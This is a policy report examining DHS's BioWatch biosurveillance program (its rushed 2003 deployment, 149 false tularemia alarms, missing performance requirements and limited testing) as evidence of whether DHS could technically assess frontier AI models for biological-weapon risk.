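# BioWatch and DHS Biosurveillance as Evidence of Technical Capacity to Assess AI Models

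## What BioWatch and the biosurveillance center are

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run in American cities since 2003 to give early warning if someone releases a biological weapon into the air. DHS also set up the National Biosurveillance Integration Center (NBIC) to combine data on disease outbreaks from many agencies. This is meant to help analysts notice a dangerous outbreak sooner than any one agency would.

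For two decades, DHS has had to judge whether BioWatch's biological detection technology works and whether proposed replacements would work better. Outside auditors and scientists have examined many of those judgments. Their findings bear on how far DHS can be trusted to evaluate whether a frontier AI model could help a person build a biological weapon. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. DHS is not the only candidate for this work, since the Commerce Department has a center for testing AI models, but DHS has worked on defense against biological attack almost since its founding.

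An air sampler has very little in common with a language model. The BioWatch record is evidence about AI only if biosurveillance and assessing AI models require some of the same institutional habits, and identifying those habits takes some care.

### The anthrax letters and the 80-day deployment

In 2001, anthrax spores sent through the mail infected 22 people in the United States and killed 5 of them, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), an audit of BioWatch by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programs for Congress. Planners later came to fear an attack that would harm far more people, in which someone releases a pathogen as an aerosol, a cloud of fine particles, over a city or inside a crowded building. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026), a notice inviting state and local agencies to apply for the program's money, explains that such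 an attack makes no explosion or visible plume, and that nobody falls ill at once. By the time patients reach a hospital, the agent may have spread widely and the best time for treatment may have passed.

Biosurveillance is the work of collecting and interpreting information about disease and other threats to the health of people, animals and plants, and passing it on early enough for someone to act. Most of it is long-established work by trained professionals, who watch for signs of pathogens in people, animals, crops, food and the environment, investigate, and report what they confirm. BioWatch adds a different source of information by sampling the air, which can provide information before anyone gets sick. NBIC adds no new source, so any contribution it makes comes from how it uses information that other agencies already have.

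DHS was created in 2002, and President George W. Bush announced BioWatch in his January 2003 State of the Union address. Within 80 days, DHS had put samplers in 20 major metropolitan areas by adapting equipment already used for other kinds of air monitoring. According to GAO, officials saw an urgent need to deploy useful technologies, even immature ones, because an attack could be catastrophic. The National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the US government, reviewed the program in 2011 and concluded that the first deployment had been too fast for sufficient testing, validation and evaluation.

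DHS fielded BioWatch first and left most of the testing for later. That choice can be defended. If a mass-casualty attack might come within months, a detector of unknown quality could well be better than none, and a year of careful trials would delay any protection. But from then on, a poor test result could no longer prevent the deployment and could only reflect badly on a program that already had staff, laboratories, a budget and partners in 20 cities.

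GAO dates the formal start of BioWatch to January 10, 2003, before the White House issued its general framework for biodefense, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10, in 2004. A footnote in the same GAO audit describes the program as a response to the directive, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. The directive divided biodefense into four areas: threat awareness, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery. BioWatch falls under surveillance and detection. How much it can achieve depends heavily on the response to a warning, most of which DHS does not control.

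In 2005 DHS added about ten more jurisdictions, indoor samplers in three places it considered high-risk, and spare capacity for events such as political conventions and major sports games. This enlarged system, called Generation-2 or Gen-2, was still in use when GAO reported in 2015 and cost nearly $87 million a year. Workers collect filters by hand and drive them to laboratories, where technicians test them using the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. DHS spent years on an automated successor, Generation-3, and canceled it in April 2014.

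Gen-2's scale has hardly changed since. In its 2026 notice, DHS reports more than 600 sampling units in over 30 metropolitan areas across 22 states and says the program "protects roughly one-third of the U.S. population." "Covers" would be a safer verb, because DHS has had trouble establishing whether the samplers protect the people who live near them.

The federal government manages BioWatch, but local people operate it. In each jurisdiction, an advisory committee or equivalent group of public health officials, first responders and others oversees the daily filter rounds. When a laboratory verifies a positive sample, called a BioWatch Actionable Result, the committee works with DHS to decide whether it indicates danger. Much of the judgment therefore takes place outside DHS, in city and county health departments.

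### Who has run the program

Responsibility for BioWatch has moved three times. The Science and Technology Directorate, the research arm of DHS, managed it until 2007. The Office of Health Affairs then took over and ran the Generation-3 tests. In 2018 BioWatch and NBIC both moved to a new Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, which also dealt with chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. In the DHS spending law for fiscal 2026, Congress agreed to dismantle that office, and BioWatch now belongs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS best known for disaster relief.

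The CWMD Office's performance and legal authority had been in doubt for some time. HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* quotes a letter in which leaders of the congressional homeland security committees wrote that the office might be struggling with its mission. They were responding to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, based on talks with more than 30 current and former employees and contractors, which reported that DHS had quietly cut back or dismantled several counterterrorism programs. The office's legal authority was due to expire on December 21, 2023, and after that date the office continued only because of successive spending laws. DHS (2026) wrote in a summary of the effects of a government shutdown that the office had no legal authority to exist during a lapse in funding, and that a significant lapse would interrupt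 biological detection.

Since fiscal 2007, Congress has barred DHS from using its money to reorganize itself under the Homeland Security Act without explicit permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), the administration asked for an exception that would let it dismantle the CWMD Office completely, and Congress agreed and stopped funding the office. The law, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for April 30, allows DHS to reassign the office's functions to other parts of the department. It also gives FEMA $83.657 million for a "Biological Support Program." That line does not mention BioWatch, but it very probably funds the program, because the sum is close to what BioWatch cost in 2015 and FEMA's grant notice of July 2026 places BioWatch in a directorate of its Office of Resilience.

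FEMA may not keep everything it has inherited. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, the explanatory statement on the spending bill, directs FEMA to propose how it would divide the money for overseeing the transferred programs and invites it to recommend "efficiencies or reductions."

BioWatch's moves between offices make it harder to draw conclusions from its record. One office rushed samplers into 20 cities in 2003, a different one tested the automated detector in 2010 and 2011, and FEMA ran neither effort. If DHS ever seriously assesses an AI model, the people who do it may never have worked on BioWatch. The record therefore reveals little about particular experts, but it can show how the department as a whole sets requirements, commissions tests and makes decisions. The moves help somewhat with this, because a weakness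 that persisted through several offices would suggest a problem with the department rather than with one badly run office. So would a weakness that also appeared in DHS programs unrelated to biology.

### What GAO audits can and cannot show

Much of the public evidence on BioWatch comes from GAO, whose audits usually start with a request from members of Congress. GAO staff worked on the 2015 report from December 2013 to October 2015. They read test plans, test results and computer modeling studies, and interviewed officials at DHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the Defense Department's test agencies. They also hired outside specialists in microbiology, biological detection and aerobiology (the study of airborne organisms).

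GAO then compared DHS's tests with outside standards. For Gen-2, these included a framework for evaluating biological detectors that the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, had published in 2004. For the automated detector, GAO used a list of best practices that it had drawn up with the National Academies. DHS generally concurred with GAO's 2015 recommendations, which it was free to reject.

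Documents and interviews can answer some questions fairly conclusively, such as whether DHS wrote down the system's requirements before testing it and whether anyone combined the test results with the modeling studies. An agency also gets the chance to correct the auditors before they publish.

GAO's main finding in 2015 was that DHS lacked reliable information about BioWatch's ability to detect an attack. GAO released no test organisms and ran no samplers, so its audit cannot show whether the system works well or hardly works. People who cite the audit as proof that BioWatch fails are reading too much into it. The audit is still fairly direct evidence of how well DHS assesses technology, which is the question in this report.

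Members of Congress tend to ask for audits of programs that already worry them. In 2011, for example, members asked GAO to look at the automated detector because they had doubts about the rigor of DHS's effort. Troubled programs are therefore overrepresented in GAO's reports on DHS technology, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often such programs fail. Auditors who work mainly from documents may also miss some of what engineers knew but never wrote down.

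DHS tested the automated detector between May 2010 and June 2011, but GAO did not publish its complete list of best practices until March 2015, so DHS cannot be faulted for failing to follow the list exactly. The late publication excuses little about Gen-2, because the National Research Council's framework was available from 2004, before DHS expanded the network.

### What "technical capacity" means

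"Technical capacity" here means the ability to set a standard that a technology must meet, design a test for whether it does, interpret the result together with its uncertainty, and act on what the result implies. People often use the phrase more loosely to mean having scientists on staff.

The aim of detecting a large attack becomes a standard only when someone specifies how large an attack, of what kind, and how reliably the system must detect it. Without those details, a laboratory can still test the system and measure its performance accurately, but nobody can say whether it passed. For an AI model, the corresponding standard would be a level of uplift above which the assessor would call the model dangerous. Uplift is how much more a person achieves at a task with the model than without it.

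Test design is difficult in biodefense, however large the budget, because nobody can release live anthrax over a city to check whether the samplers detect it. Testers have to use a simulant (a harmless or killed organism that stands in for the dangerous one), work in a sealed chamber, or model the attack on a computer. Each substitute differs from a real attack in ways that could change the result, and interpreting a test is largely a matter of working out how much those differences matter. A sampler that detects a killed bacterium in clean chamber air might do worse in a street full of smoke and dust, and an assessor has to estimate how much worse and state how uncertain the estimate is.

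The last of the four abilities, acting on a result, is the least scientific and perhaps the easiest to overlook. An agency with excellent laboratories can still buy a bad system because it has promised one to Congress, and canceling a project whose benefits nobody has demonstrated can be a sound decision even when the agency's testing is mediocre. The cancellation of Generation-3 therefore does not automatically count against DHS, and it may even count in its favor.

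The definition leaves out operational skill, because an organization can run a device reliably for twenty years without learning whether it works. Collecting filters from hundreds of machines every day of the year and getting them to a laboratory on time is a real achievement, and most of the performance measures in FEMA's grant notice cover that kind of work.

It also leaves open who does the testing. DHS has relied heavily on others for this, especially the Energy Department's national laboratories, which is fine. A department can hire people to run a test and even to analyze the data, but it is much harder to hire someone to decide what the technology is for, or how much uncertainty is tolerable before the department commits public money and asks city officials to rely on the result. If the department does not settle those questions clearly, it will probably get vague answers, even from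 good contractors.

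## How an air sample becomes an alarm, and why the alarms were false

A BioWatch sampler draws air through a dry filter for up to 24 hours. Getting the filter to a laboratory can take another 4 hours, and testing it up to 8 more. A bacterium that lands on the filter early in the sampling period may therefore go undetected for 36 hours, and one that lands just before collection for about 12. GAO reported these timings in 2015 and again in *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021).

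### From filter to alarm

The filter traps pollen, brake dust, soil and many harmless microbes along with anything dangerous. Technicians have to cut and fold each filter by hand to fit it into a tube, according to *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats* (Dunbar, Pillai and colleagues, 2018). The technicians then extract any DNA on the filter and test it with PCR.

PCR copies DNA by doubling it in repeated cycles. In each cycle, heat separates the two strands of each DNA molecule, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Short pieces of DNA called primers determine which stretch the enzyme copies, so the reaction should amplify only DNA that matches them. In theory, 30 cycles turn one molecule into about a billion. A fluorescent marker glows more brightly as the copies accumulate, and the instrument records the cycle at which the glow rises above the background.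 That cycle comes later if there was less matching DNA at the start.

The laboratory first runs one screening test for each agent on the BioWatch list, looking for a single stretch of DNA, or "signature." If a screening test is positive, technicians run verification tests for at least three other signatures of the same agent. The National Academies' *BioWatch PCR Assays* (2015) explains that a screening test should miss as little as possible, even if it reacts to some harmless samples, because the verification tests can catch those mistakes. The verification tests should be much less likely to react to harmless samples, since officials will act on the results.

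If verification is also positive, the director of the local laboratory or a deputy declares a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR), sometimes after consulting DHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Local officials then hold a conference call, and then a national one with federal agencies. Before deciding what to do, the local committee can request more samples from the area, check for unusual illness and ask whether there is any intelligence about a threat.

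DHS told the National Academies that a BAR does not necessarily mean that an attack has happened, that the organism was alive or infectious, or that anyone is at risk. PCR detects DNA, which dead bacteria also contain. The National Academies still thought that DNA from a dead pathogen deserved investigation, since it might come from a failed attack.

The officials who must decide how to respond to a BAR rarely face one, so they need practice. From 2015 to 2018, BioWatch staff ran full-scale exercises with the cities. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), the exercises showed that some key officials did not know about, or did not attend, the meetings at which others declared a BAR. Some state and local officials hesitated to use the available means of warning the public. After BioWatch joined the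 CWMD Office in December 2018, the office's leaders stopped the program from running the exercises and left them to the cities.

### The 149 alarms and the relatives of tularemia

From 2003 through 2014, BioWatch laboratories declared 149 BARs, none with any known link to an attack or a threat to public health. GAO found that all of them came from tests for just two kinds of bacteria: *Brucella*, which mainly affects cattle, and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularemia, or rabbit fever. The tularemia tests produced most of them.

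Tularemia makes a plausible weapon. As few as ten bacteria can infect a person, according to Government Executive's *Something in the Air* (2005), and the disease can kill without treatment, although it does not spread from person to person. The bacterium also lives in mice, squirrels and rabbits, and about 200 Americans a year catch the disease naturally. *Tularemia in a Park, Philadelphia, Pennsylvania* (Sinclair, Newton and colleagues, 2008) reported a natural occurrence in a city park and warned that nobody knew enough about where such pathogens live in cities to tell natural infection from an attack.

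Most of the alarms, however, probably came from a harmless relative of the tularemia bacterium, according to GAO. This "near neighbor" lives in the environment and shares much of the bacterium's DNA. *Genomic characterization of Francisella tularensis and other diverse Francisella species* (Wagner, Birdsell and colleagues, 2022) explains why the two are so hard to separate. Almost all the DNA common to every tularemia strain also occurs in other *Francisella* species. Comparing all the available genomes, the researchers found only six coding stretches that were in every tularemia strain and in no near neighbor that had been isolated. Many of the relatives will not grow in a laboratory, so scientists may not know they exist until one causes a false positive. Each newly discovered species can also turn out to share a stretch that had seemed unique to tularemia.

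Verification did not prevent these false alarms because the tests can all be wrong for the same reason. A relative of the tularemia bacterium that shares one of its signatures is likely to share others, so it can set off both the screening test and the verification tests. Repeating the tests on the same filter does not help, because the relative's DNA is on the filter. If the tests' errors were independent, and a screening test and three verification tests each reacted wrongly to 1 harmless sample in 100 (an invented figure), all four would be wrong together only once in 100 million samples.

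Accounts differ on whether anyone could have known this in 2003. Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to look for the harmless relatives or to measure how common they were. But in the Los Angeles Times' *The biodefender that cries wolf* (2012), members of a scientific working group set up by the Pentagon say they were trying to establish how often certain germs appear in nature, so that a detector could distinguish an attack from the background, when administration officials disbanded the group. Both accounts may be partly true, since the group could have known that a baseline was missing without knowing which relatives it would find.

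There had also been a warning in February 2002, when scientists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory placed 16 prototype samplers around Salt Lake City for the Winter Olympics. One at the airport tested positive for anthrax, and so did four retests. Utah's governor, Mike Leavitt, put hazardous-materials crews on standby but waited for a final round of testing, which came back negative at about 9 p.m. Nobody has ever identified the cause of the false positives. A year later, the JASON group, a panel of scientists who advise the Defense Department, expressed surprise that nobody had formally studied the incident and advised that a blanket national deployment was unrealistic. DHS barely existed at the time and the White House was driving the schedule, so the department does not bear most of the blame for ignoring the warning, but it did inherit a detector with a known, unexplained failure.

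### How DHS changed the tests

DHS eventually made changes that reduced the alarms, or probably did. In March 2008 it dropped the *Brucella* tests because CDC had moved the bacterium to a lower threat category. In August 2011 it adopted a stricter limit on how many PCR cycles a sample could take to register as positive. Each cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so lowering such a limit by three cycles would require about eight times as much matching DNA for a positive result. A stricter limit screens out weak, accidental matches, but it generally also makes the test less sensitive.

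Laboratories had been using CDC's tests for both screening and verification. Between November 2011 and December 2012, DHS replaced the screening tests with Defense Department tests that looked for different signatures. The last change, which addressed the problem most directly, came in December 2012, when the laboratories began using verification tests designed to distinguish the disease-causing *Francisella* species from the harmless ones.

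The yearly number of BARs fell while DHS was making these changes, and there were none between the last change and the end of 2014. Before that, alarms had apparently become more common. The Los Angeles Times reported that federal agencies had documented 56 false alarms through 2008. If that figure and GAO's 149 are counts of the same thing, the other 93 occurred from 2009 through 2012, or about 23 a year, up from about 9 a year through 2008.

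GAO did not analyze how much the new tests contributed to the decline, and the annual numbers had varied widely in earlier years for unexplained reasons. Still, two years without a single alarm is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the cause is probably that the new tests were built to recognize the harmless relatives. DHS seems to have found a technical remedy, but the program took more than nine years from the first alarm to put it in place.

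GAO's count stops at the end of 2014, and the evidence from later years is less direct. Wagner and colleagues obtained 43 air filters from the summer and autumn of 2018, 37 from Houston and six from Miami, on which earlier PCR tests had indicated *Francisella* DNA. Detailed sequencing found relatives of the tularemia bacterium but not the bacterium itself. Their paper does not name BioWatch, but it says the filters came from portable units that ran for 24 hours at confidential permanent sites, a description that closely fits BioWatch. Finding some kind of *Francisella* on a filter is not enough for a BAR, so these 43 filters cannot be added to GAO's count. They indicate, however, that the source of the old alarms was still in Houston's air 15 years after the first one.

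Better tests are possible. *Reorganized Genomic Taxonomy of Francisellaceae Enables Design of Robust Environmental PCR Assays* describes tests that correctly separated 40 tularemia strains from 44 near neighbors. But the National Academies concluded that no permanent fix exists, because bacteria keep evolving and researchers keep finding new relatives. BioWatch would have to keep checking its tests against a growing collection of these relatives.

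### Houston, Washington and Denver

Houston had the first reported alarm. CIDRAP News' *Signs of tularemia agent detected in Houston air* (2003) reported low levels of the tularemia organism on filters from October 4, 5 and 6, and no human cases. The city's health director, Mary desVignes-Kendrick, wanted to ask hospitals whether they might be missing early cases or mistaking them for flu. She told the Los Angeles Times that DHS instructed her not to tell doctors and nurses which disease she was looking for. After a week without patients, officials concluded that there had been no attack.

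The next alarm came just before the Super Bowl on February 1, 2004, from a sampler two blocks from the stadium. DesVignes-Kendrick was skeptical by then, but she and other officials checked with the hospitals again before dismissing the alarm, and the game went ahead. Three weeks later, Charles McQueary, who ran the DHS research arm that then managed BioWatch, told a House subcommittee, "We have yet to have our first false alarm."

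The Washington incident of September 2005 lasted longer, though nobody fell ill. Filters from the National Mall and nearby showed signs of the bacterium that causes tularemia after a weekend when tens of thousands of people came for a book festival and a protest against the Iraq War. Federal officials debated for days whether to quarantine the Mall and tell visitors to get checked. At first they decided not to alert local doctors because they feared causing a panic. A nationwide alert to health departments went out only on September 30, six days after the first detection, according to Boston University's *Government's Response to Tularemia Concerns Some*.

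Those six days are more worrying than the alarm itself. Officials spent them deciding whether to believe a warning that was valuable only because it came early. If the release had been real, many of the victims would already have left the city without knowing they needed antibiotics.

In Denver, the alarm came on August 28, 2008, the last day of the Democratic National Convention, hours before Barack Obama was to speak to some 80,000 people. A sampler the Secret Service had installed near the media trucks had tested positive for tularemia. None of the state-run samplers had, and hospitals knew of no unusual cases. The Environmental Protection Agency had a team ready to collect more samples, but the team would have had to wear conspicuous protective suits, which state officials thought would wreck the convention.

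Chris Lindley of the Colorado health department decided to send state workers in ordinary clothes to take soil, water and other samples. He recalled that no official on the national call would say whether this was the right response. The samples contained no pathogen, and at 3 p.m. Colorado declared the matter closed. A shade tree 12 yards from the sampler had attracted squirrels, which can carry tularemia, but nobody established what, if anything, linked them to the result.

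Colorado's officials handled this sensibly. They looked for independent evidence from the other samplers, the hospitals and fresh samples, and it was all consistent. But they also had to improvise, because five years into the program there was evidently no agreed rule for how to respond to one positive sampler at a crowded event, or for who had the authority to call off the response.

The 149 BARs don't include every scare. During the February 2008 Super Bowl in Arizona, air collected in the first half of the game tested positive for anthrax, and officials held a conference call at 2 a.m. before learning that it was a false alarm. GAO found no anthrax BAR in the program's history, so that result presumably never passed verification. DHS later said that the Washington results had not met its standard for an alert either. Preliminary results can cause considerable disruption, and nobody has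 published a count of them.

### The argument over "false positive"

DHS officials long maintained that the alarms were not false. McQueary believed that the Houston samplers had found genuine tularemia bacteria, and argued that a machine cannot determine whether a terrorist released them. Other officials told the Los Angeles Times that BioWatch had accurately detected some organism each time, even if it was harmless. Ned Calonge, Colorado's chief medical officer during the Denver alarm, said, "The only times it goes off, it's wrong." Critics like him judged the system by whether there had been an attack.

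The National Academies define a false positive as a test result indicating that an agent is in the sample when it is not, a definition that doesn't fully fit either side's position. Under this definition, a detection of tularemia bacteria that a squirrel in Denver had shed onto a filter would be correct even though there was no attack, but a detection triggered by DNA from a harmless relative would be a false positive.

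Calonge's definition measures how useful the alarm is to someone deciding whether to evacuate a stadium. The National Academies' definition measures whether the laboratory test can tell one species from another, which scientists need to know to improve the test. McQueary's version would have met that standard if the bacteria had been the target species, but nobody ever established that they were, and researchers later found harmless relatives in the Houston area. The weaker claim, that BioWatch always found some organism, rules out little more than laboratory contamination and equipment malfunction, and a tularemia test that reacts to a different organism has still failed.

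DHS was also inconsistent about whether to call the alarms false positives. After the Washington incident, the department told Senator Susan Collins's office that the result was a false positive, according to Boston University. Jeffrey Stiefel, who ran BioWatch at the time, said the current theory was an environmental source and there was not enough data to know whether it had been an attack. By 2015, DHS officials were telling GAO that they had changed the tests to reduce false positives. Dunbar and colleagues, whose group included a DHS scientist, called all 149 alarms false positives.

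Because DHS had told Congress that BioWatch had no false alarms, it had little reason to publish an error rate, which city officials needed to decide how seriously to take a BAR. Several local health officials also told the Los Angeles Times that DHS had asked them not to discuss their alarms, so a health director facing a first BAR could not easily learn from colleagues how earlier ones had turned out.

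### Why most alarms would be false anyway

Even an excellent test will produce mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. About 600 collectors, each using one filter a day, produce 219,000 samples a year, or about 2.6 million over 12 years. At that rate, 149 BARs is roughly 1 for every 17,600 samples, so more than 99.99% of samples correctly produced no alarm.

The true rate was higher, because the network was smaller in its early years. The rate can also be estimated from the number of PCR tests BioWatch had run by 2013, which was reportedly more than 7 million, according to the National Academies. If laboratories ran about five tests on each filter, that would be some 1.4 million filters, or one BAR for every 9,400 filters. Missed samples hardly affect the estimate. The DHS Office of Inspector General counted 906 samples that cities failed to collect in 2018 and 2019 because samplers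 had lost power, about 0.25 percent of the samples that a network of 600 samplers should have produced in the period the figures cover.

By the usual standards of laboratory testing, an error rate of 1 in 9,400 is very good. For a city official, though, the relevant number is the chance that an alarm is real once it has happened:

chance that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

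BioWatch averaged 12.4 BARs a year, or 124 a decade. Suppose the samplers also detected one terrorist attack per decade, which produced one BAR. Then 1 BAR in 125, or 0.8%, would come from an attack. One attack a decade is a pessimistic guess, given that there were none in the 12 years GAO examined. At one attack a century, the share would be about 0.08%.

If there were one attack a decade, an alarm would have an even chance of being real only if the whole network produced no more than one false alarm in ten years, or 1 in 2.19 million samples. The network had no false alarms in the two years after December 2012, which is encouraging but can't establish that the new tests have a rate this low. If the rate were 1.5 false alarms a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in two years, and an alarm would have roughly a 6% chance of being real.

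The calculation treats every alarm alike, but officials do not have to. A large release would probably reach several samplers, so several positives at once should worry them more than one. Sick patients or a warning from an intelligence agency would raise the probability of an attack much further. But several positives do not prove an attack, since three samplers tested positive in Houston in October 2003 when there had been none.

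A low probability of an attack can still justify a response. DHS designed BioWatch for attacks that could cause 10,000 casualties, and a 0.8% chance of 10,000 casualties is 80 expected casualties, which easily justifies calling hospitals and taking more samples. Giving antibiotics to a whole city is harder to justify, because some people will react badly to the drugs and a few may die. Dunbar and colleagues argue that before treating a population, officials need positive results from more than one place, proof that the organism is alive and an estimate of the area exposed, none of which a BAR from a single sampler provides.

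The National Academies recognized that most BARs would not be attacks and considered this inherent in any system that looks for very rare events. The 149 alarms are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that DHS was bad at choosing or running a test. Its failure to plan for them is stronger evidence against the department. Stiefel warned in 2005 that after a wrong alarm "you no longer trust that system, and the system is useless." Yet DHS did not give cities a published error rate or a settled rule for how strong the evidence had to be before they acted.

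Officials learned from experience not to act on a BioWatch alarm alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security faulted for BioWatch biological defense system*, health authorities decided to disregard every alarm, sometimes with great trepidation. CDC scientists told White House aides in 2011 that they would not release emergency medicines based only on a BioWatch alert and would wait for further sampling and analysis. This was reasonable because every alarm had been false, even though the test was right about almost every sample, but waiting gave up some of the time that BioWatch was supposed to save.

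## Whether BioWatch could detect an attack

BioWatch reacted to something harmless 149 times, but these false alarms are almost no help in estimating how likely it is to miss a real attack. The samplers have never been exposed to a known attack, so DHS has had to rely on tests and calculations. DHS told GAO that Gen-2 could detect catastrophic attacks, which it defined as attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. A casualty here is anyone who falls ill from the agent, whether or not they die.

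In October 2015, GAO concluded that DHS did not have reliable information about whether BioWatch could detect a catastrophic attack. DHS had paid for tests of the equipment, but in the 12 years since the first deployment it had never set technical performance requirements, so nobody could tell from the test results whether the system was good enough. DHS therefore could not say, with any defined level of statistical certainty, that BioWatch would reliably detect such an attack.

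### The missing requirement

Detecting attacks that cause 10,000 casualties is an objective. A performance requirement would specify the lowest concentration of an agent that a sampler and its laboratory must detect, and how reliably they must detect it, for the whole network to have a given probability of catching an attack of a particular type and size.

Suppose a test found that the equipment reliably detects an agent at 100 units per cubic meter of air (an invented figure). If an attack that sickened 10,000 people would produce 1,000 units per cubic meter at the nearest sampler, the equipment should detect it. If the attack would produce only 10, the equipment will probably miss it. Judging whether BioWatch could detect such an attack therefore requires an estimate of the concentration at the sampler as well as the test result.

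DHS's 2008 guidance on writing requirements called for comparing test results with targets set in advance, which is also standard practice for defense systems. The BioWatch program was familiar with the idea, since it wrote requirements for Gen-3. The rush in 2003 explains why the first samplers were deployed without requirements, but not why Gen-2 still had none in 2015.

The National Academies committee that examined BioWatch's PCR tests in 2015 also lacked information on how the whole system performed and on any target for sensitivity. It wanted to explain how sensitive a test needed to be, but had to discuss this in general terms, adding the proviso "should such program targets exist."

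### Why nobody can test the whole network

BioWatch can succeed or fail at three levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The components at the lowest level are the particle collector, sample recovery, washing particles off the filter, DNA extraction, and the PCR tests.

GAO uses "detector" to mean one sampler plus the laboratory work on its filter. Testers describe a detector with three main measures. The limit of detection is the lowest concentration of an agent that it picks up with a stated reliability. The probability of detection is the chance that it registers an agent present right beside it at a given concentration. Specificity, which the false alarms called into question, is the chance that it gives a negative result when the agent is absent.

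The top level is the array, all the detectors in a city. Whether an array detects an attack depends on the quality and number of its detectors, where they are placed, where the attacker releases the agent, and the wind direction. An array of excellent detectors can therefore still be poor at detecting attacks. BioWatch's program manager told DomPrep, a publication for emergency planners, in 2014 that "if a plume misses a detector, then we won't see it."

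DHS's claim about 10,000 casualties concerns the array, which nobody can test directly. According to GAO's 2012 audit of Generation-3, the program cannot legally release any of the five BioWatch agents into the air of an American city. (BioWatch looks for six agents but treats two closely related ones as a single agent.) In 2015, nobody could test even one complete detector with a live agent indoors, because no chamber was both large enough for the sampler and test equipment and secure enough for the agents. The Army was building one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

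DHS could not change these constraints, so it had to test components and detectors with simulants and then calculate how an array would perform in a real attack, which only works if someone completes the calculation.

### The four tests

GAO identified four key tests of Gen-2. None examined an array of detectors, and only one covered a whole detector. That test took place at Dugway in 2013, ten years after the first samplers were installed. Testers released killed versions of four of the five agents into the air of a chamber at various concentrations and followed the samples from the filter to the PCR result. They used the results to estimate the limits of detection, the kind of number a requirement would specify.

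The Dugway result has several weaknesses. The testers used killed organisms, which may not behave like live ones. The chamber air contained none of the environmental material that can interfere with a detector, and the testers did not check whether a sample decays during a 24-hour collection period. They also had no stand-in for the fifth agent.

In a second test the same year, again with killed versions of four agents, Dugway measured how much material survives two of the laboratory steps, washing the filter and extracting the DNA. Losses compound from one step to the next. If, hypothetically, washing recovered half the particles and extraction recovered half their DNA, only a quarter of the original DNA would reach the PCR test. Engineers can use such measurements to decide which step to improve, but not to determine how the whole system performs.

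The Army's Edgewood Chemical Biological Center tested the collection stage in 2010. The center measured how efficiently the sampler trapped airborne particles and how many of them ended up in the liquid that laboratories analyze. The testers used synthetic particles and *Bacillus globigii*, a bacterium used in place of anthrax, at a few combinations of temperature and humidity. DHS commissioned the test to evaluate candidates for Gen-3 and included Gen-2 only for comparison.

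Los Alamos National Laboratory evaluated the PCR step over several years without using any aerosol. Its scientists ran the PCR tests on purified DNA from the agents, cloned DNA fragments and DNA from closely related organisms. They measured the smallest amount of DNA the tests could detect and checked whether the tests reacted to other organisms or common environmental substances. The list of organisms and substances came from an expert panel's recommendations, which is good practice, but the results apply only to what was on the list.

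A National Research Council committee warned that component tests may not reflect how a whole biodetection system performs, and an expert told GAO that parts of a sample can get lost between one component and the next. Multiplying the component results together may therefore misstate the detector's performance.

DHS also had evidence from an outdoor test that GAO left out of its list of key tests. The Navy's Dahlgren laboratory released a simulant for one of the agents, and the Gen-2 equipment detected it, which showed that the technology can work in open air. But the testers did not vary the concentration systematically or measure it independently, so they could not estimate the smallest release the equipment would have detected. The simulant also needed a different PCR test from the one BioWatch uses for the real agent. A specialist advising GAO also thought the equipment for releasing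 and measuring the aerosol was inadequate.

The other evidence came from routine quality checks, in which laboratories analyze filters containing real urban grime and a known dose of killed agent. The program compares the results with benchmarks based on the system's past performance. This is a sensible way to detect a decline in a laboratory's performance, but a system that had been too insensitive from the start would keep passing. Testing at a single dose also can't show how performance declines with smaller amounts of agent.

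DHS could have designed better tests using the National Research Council's 2004 framework, which proposed testing the components and the whole system with simulants and, where possible, live agents. The tests would take place in chambers and in more realistic settings, changing some factors while holding others constant. The framework favored killed strains related to the real agents because testers can use them outdoors. For example, a tester might compare a live agent with its killed relative in the laboratory, then release the relative outdoors and use the laboratory comparison to estimate how the live agent would behave there.

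DHS officials said they had based their approach on this framework. GAO found that the Dugway test of the whole system used neither the recommended strains nor any interfering material. The testers compared live and killed agents, but only for the PCR step.

### What the computer models left out

When GAO asked how DHS knew that BioWatch could detect catastrophic attacks, officials pointed to computer models that several national laboratories had built.

 

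*Use of Dispersion Modeling Tools in Optimizing Biological Detection Architectures* (Brown 2018) describes how these models work. Modelers first build a library of thousands or tens of thousands of simulated attacks, each with its own agent, release size, location, particle size and weather. For each attack, a computer calculates where the cloud goes and how many people it infects. The modelers then place simulated detectors on the map, see which attacks they detect, and move them around to get the highest score they can for the network.

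A library like this could have connected the Dugway results to DHS's objective. That would have required entering the measured limits of detection and the samplers' real positions, then counting how many of the attacks with 10,000 or more casualties the network detected. GAO found no study that did this, and DHS officials said they had not prepared such an analysis.

The best-known studies, by Sandia National Laboratories and its partners, addressed other questions, such as whether a city would do better with a few very sensitive detectors or many less sensitive ones. The researchers therefore modeled hypothetical systems with a range of sensitivities and put the detectors in ideal locations. They drew no conclusions about Gen-2, and their models may not describe it accurately if its samplers are not in ideal locations.

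A second group of studies helped DHS choose where to put real samplers. These studies included a measurement of Gen-2's sensitivity for only one of the five agents, and it came from a 2004 test of an earlier version of the system. In a 2013 internal analysis, DHS noted that differences between the two versions limited what anyone could conclude from the 2004 result.

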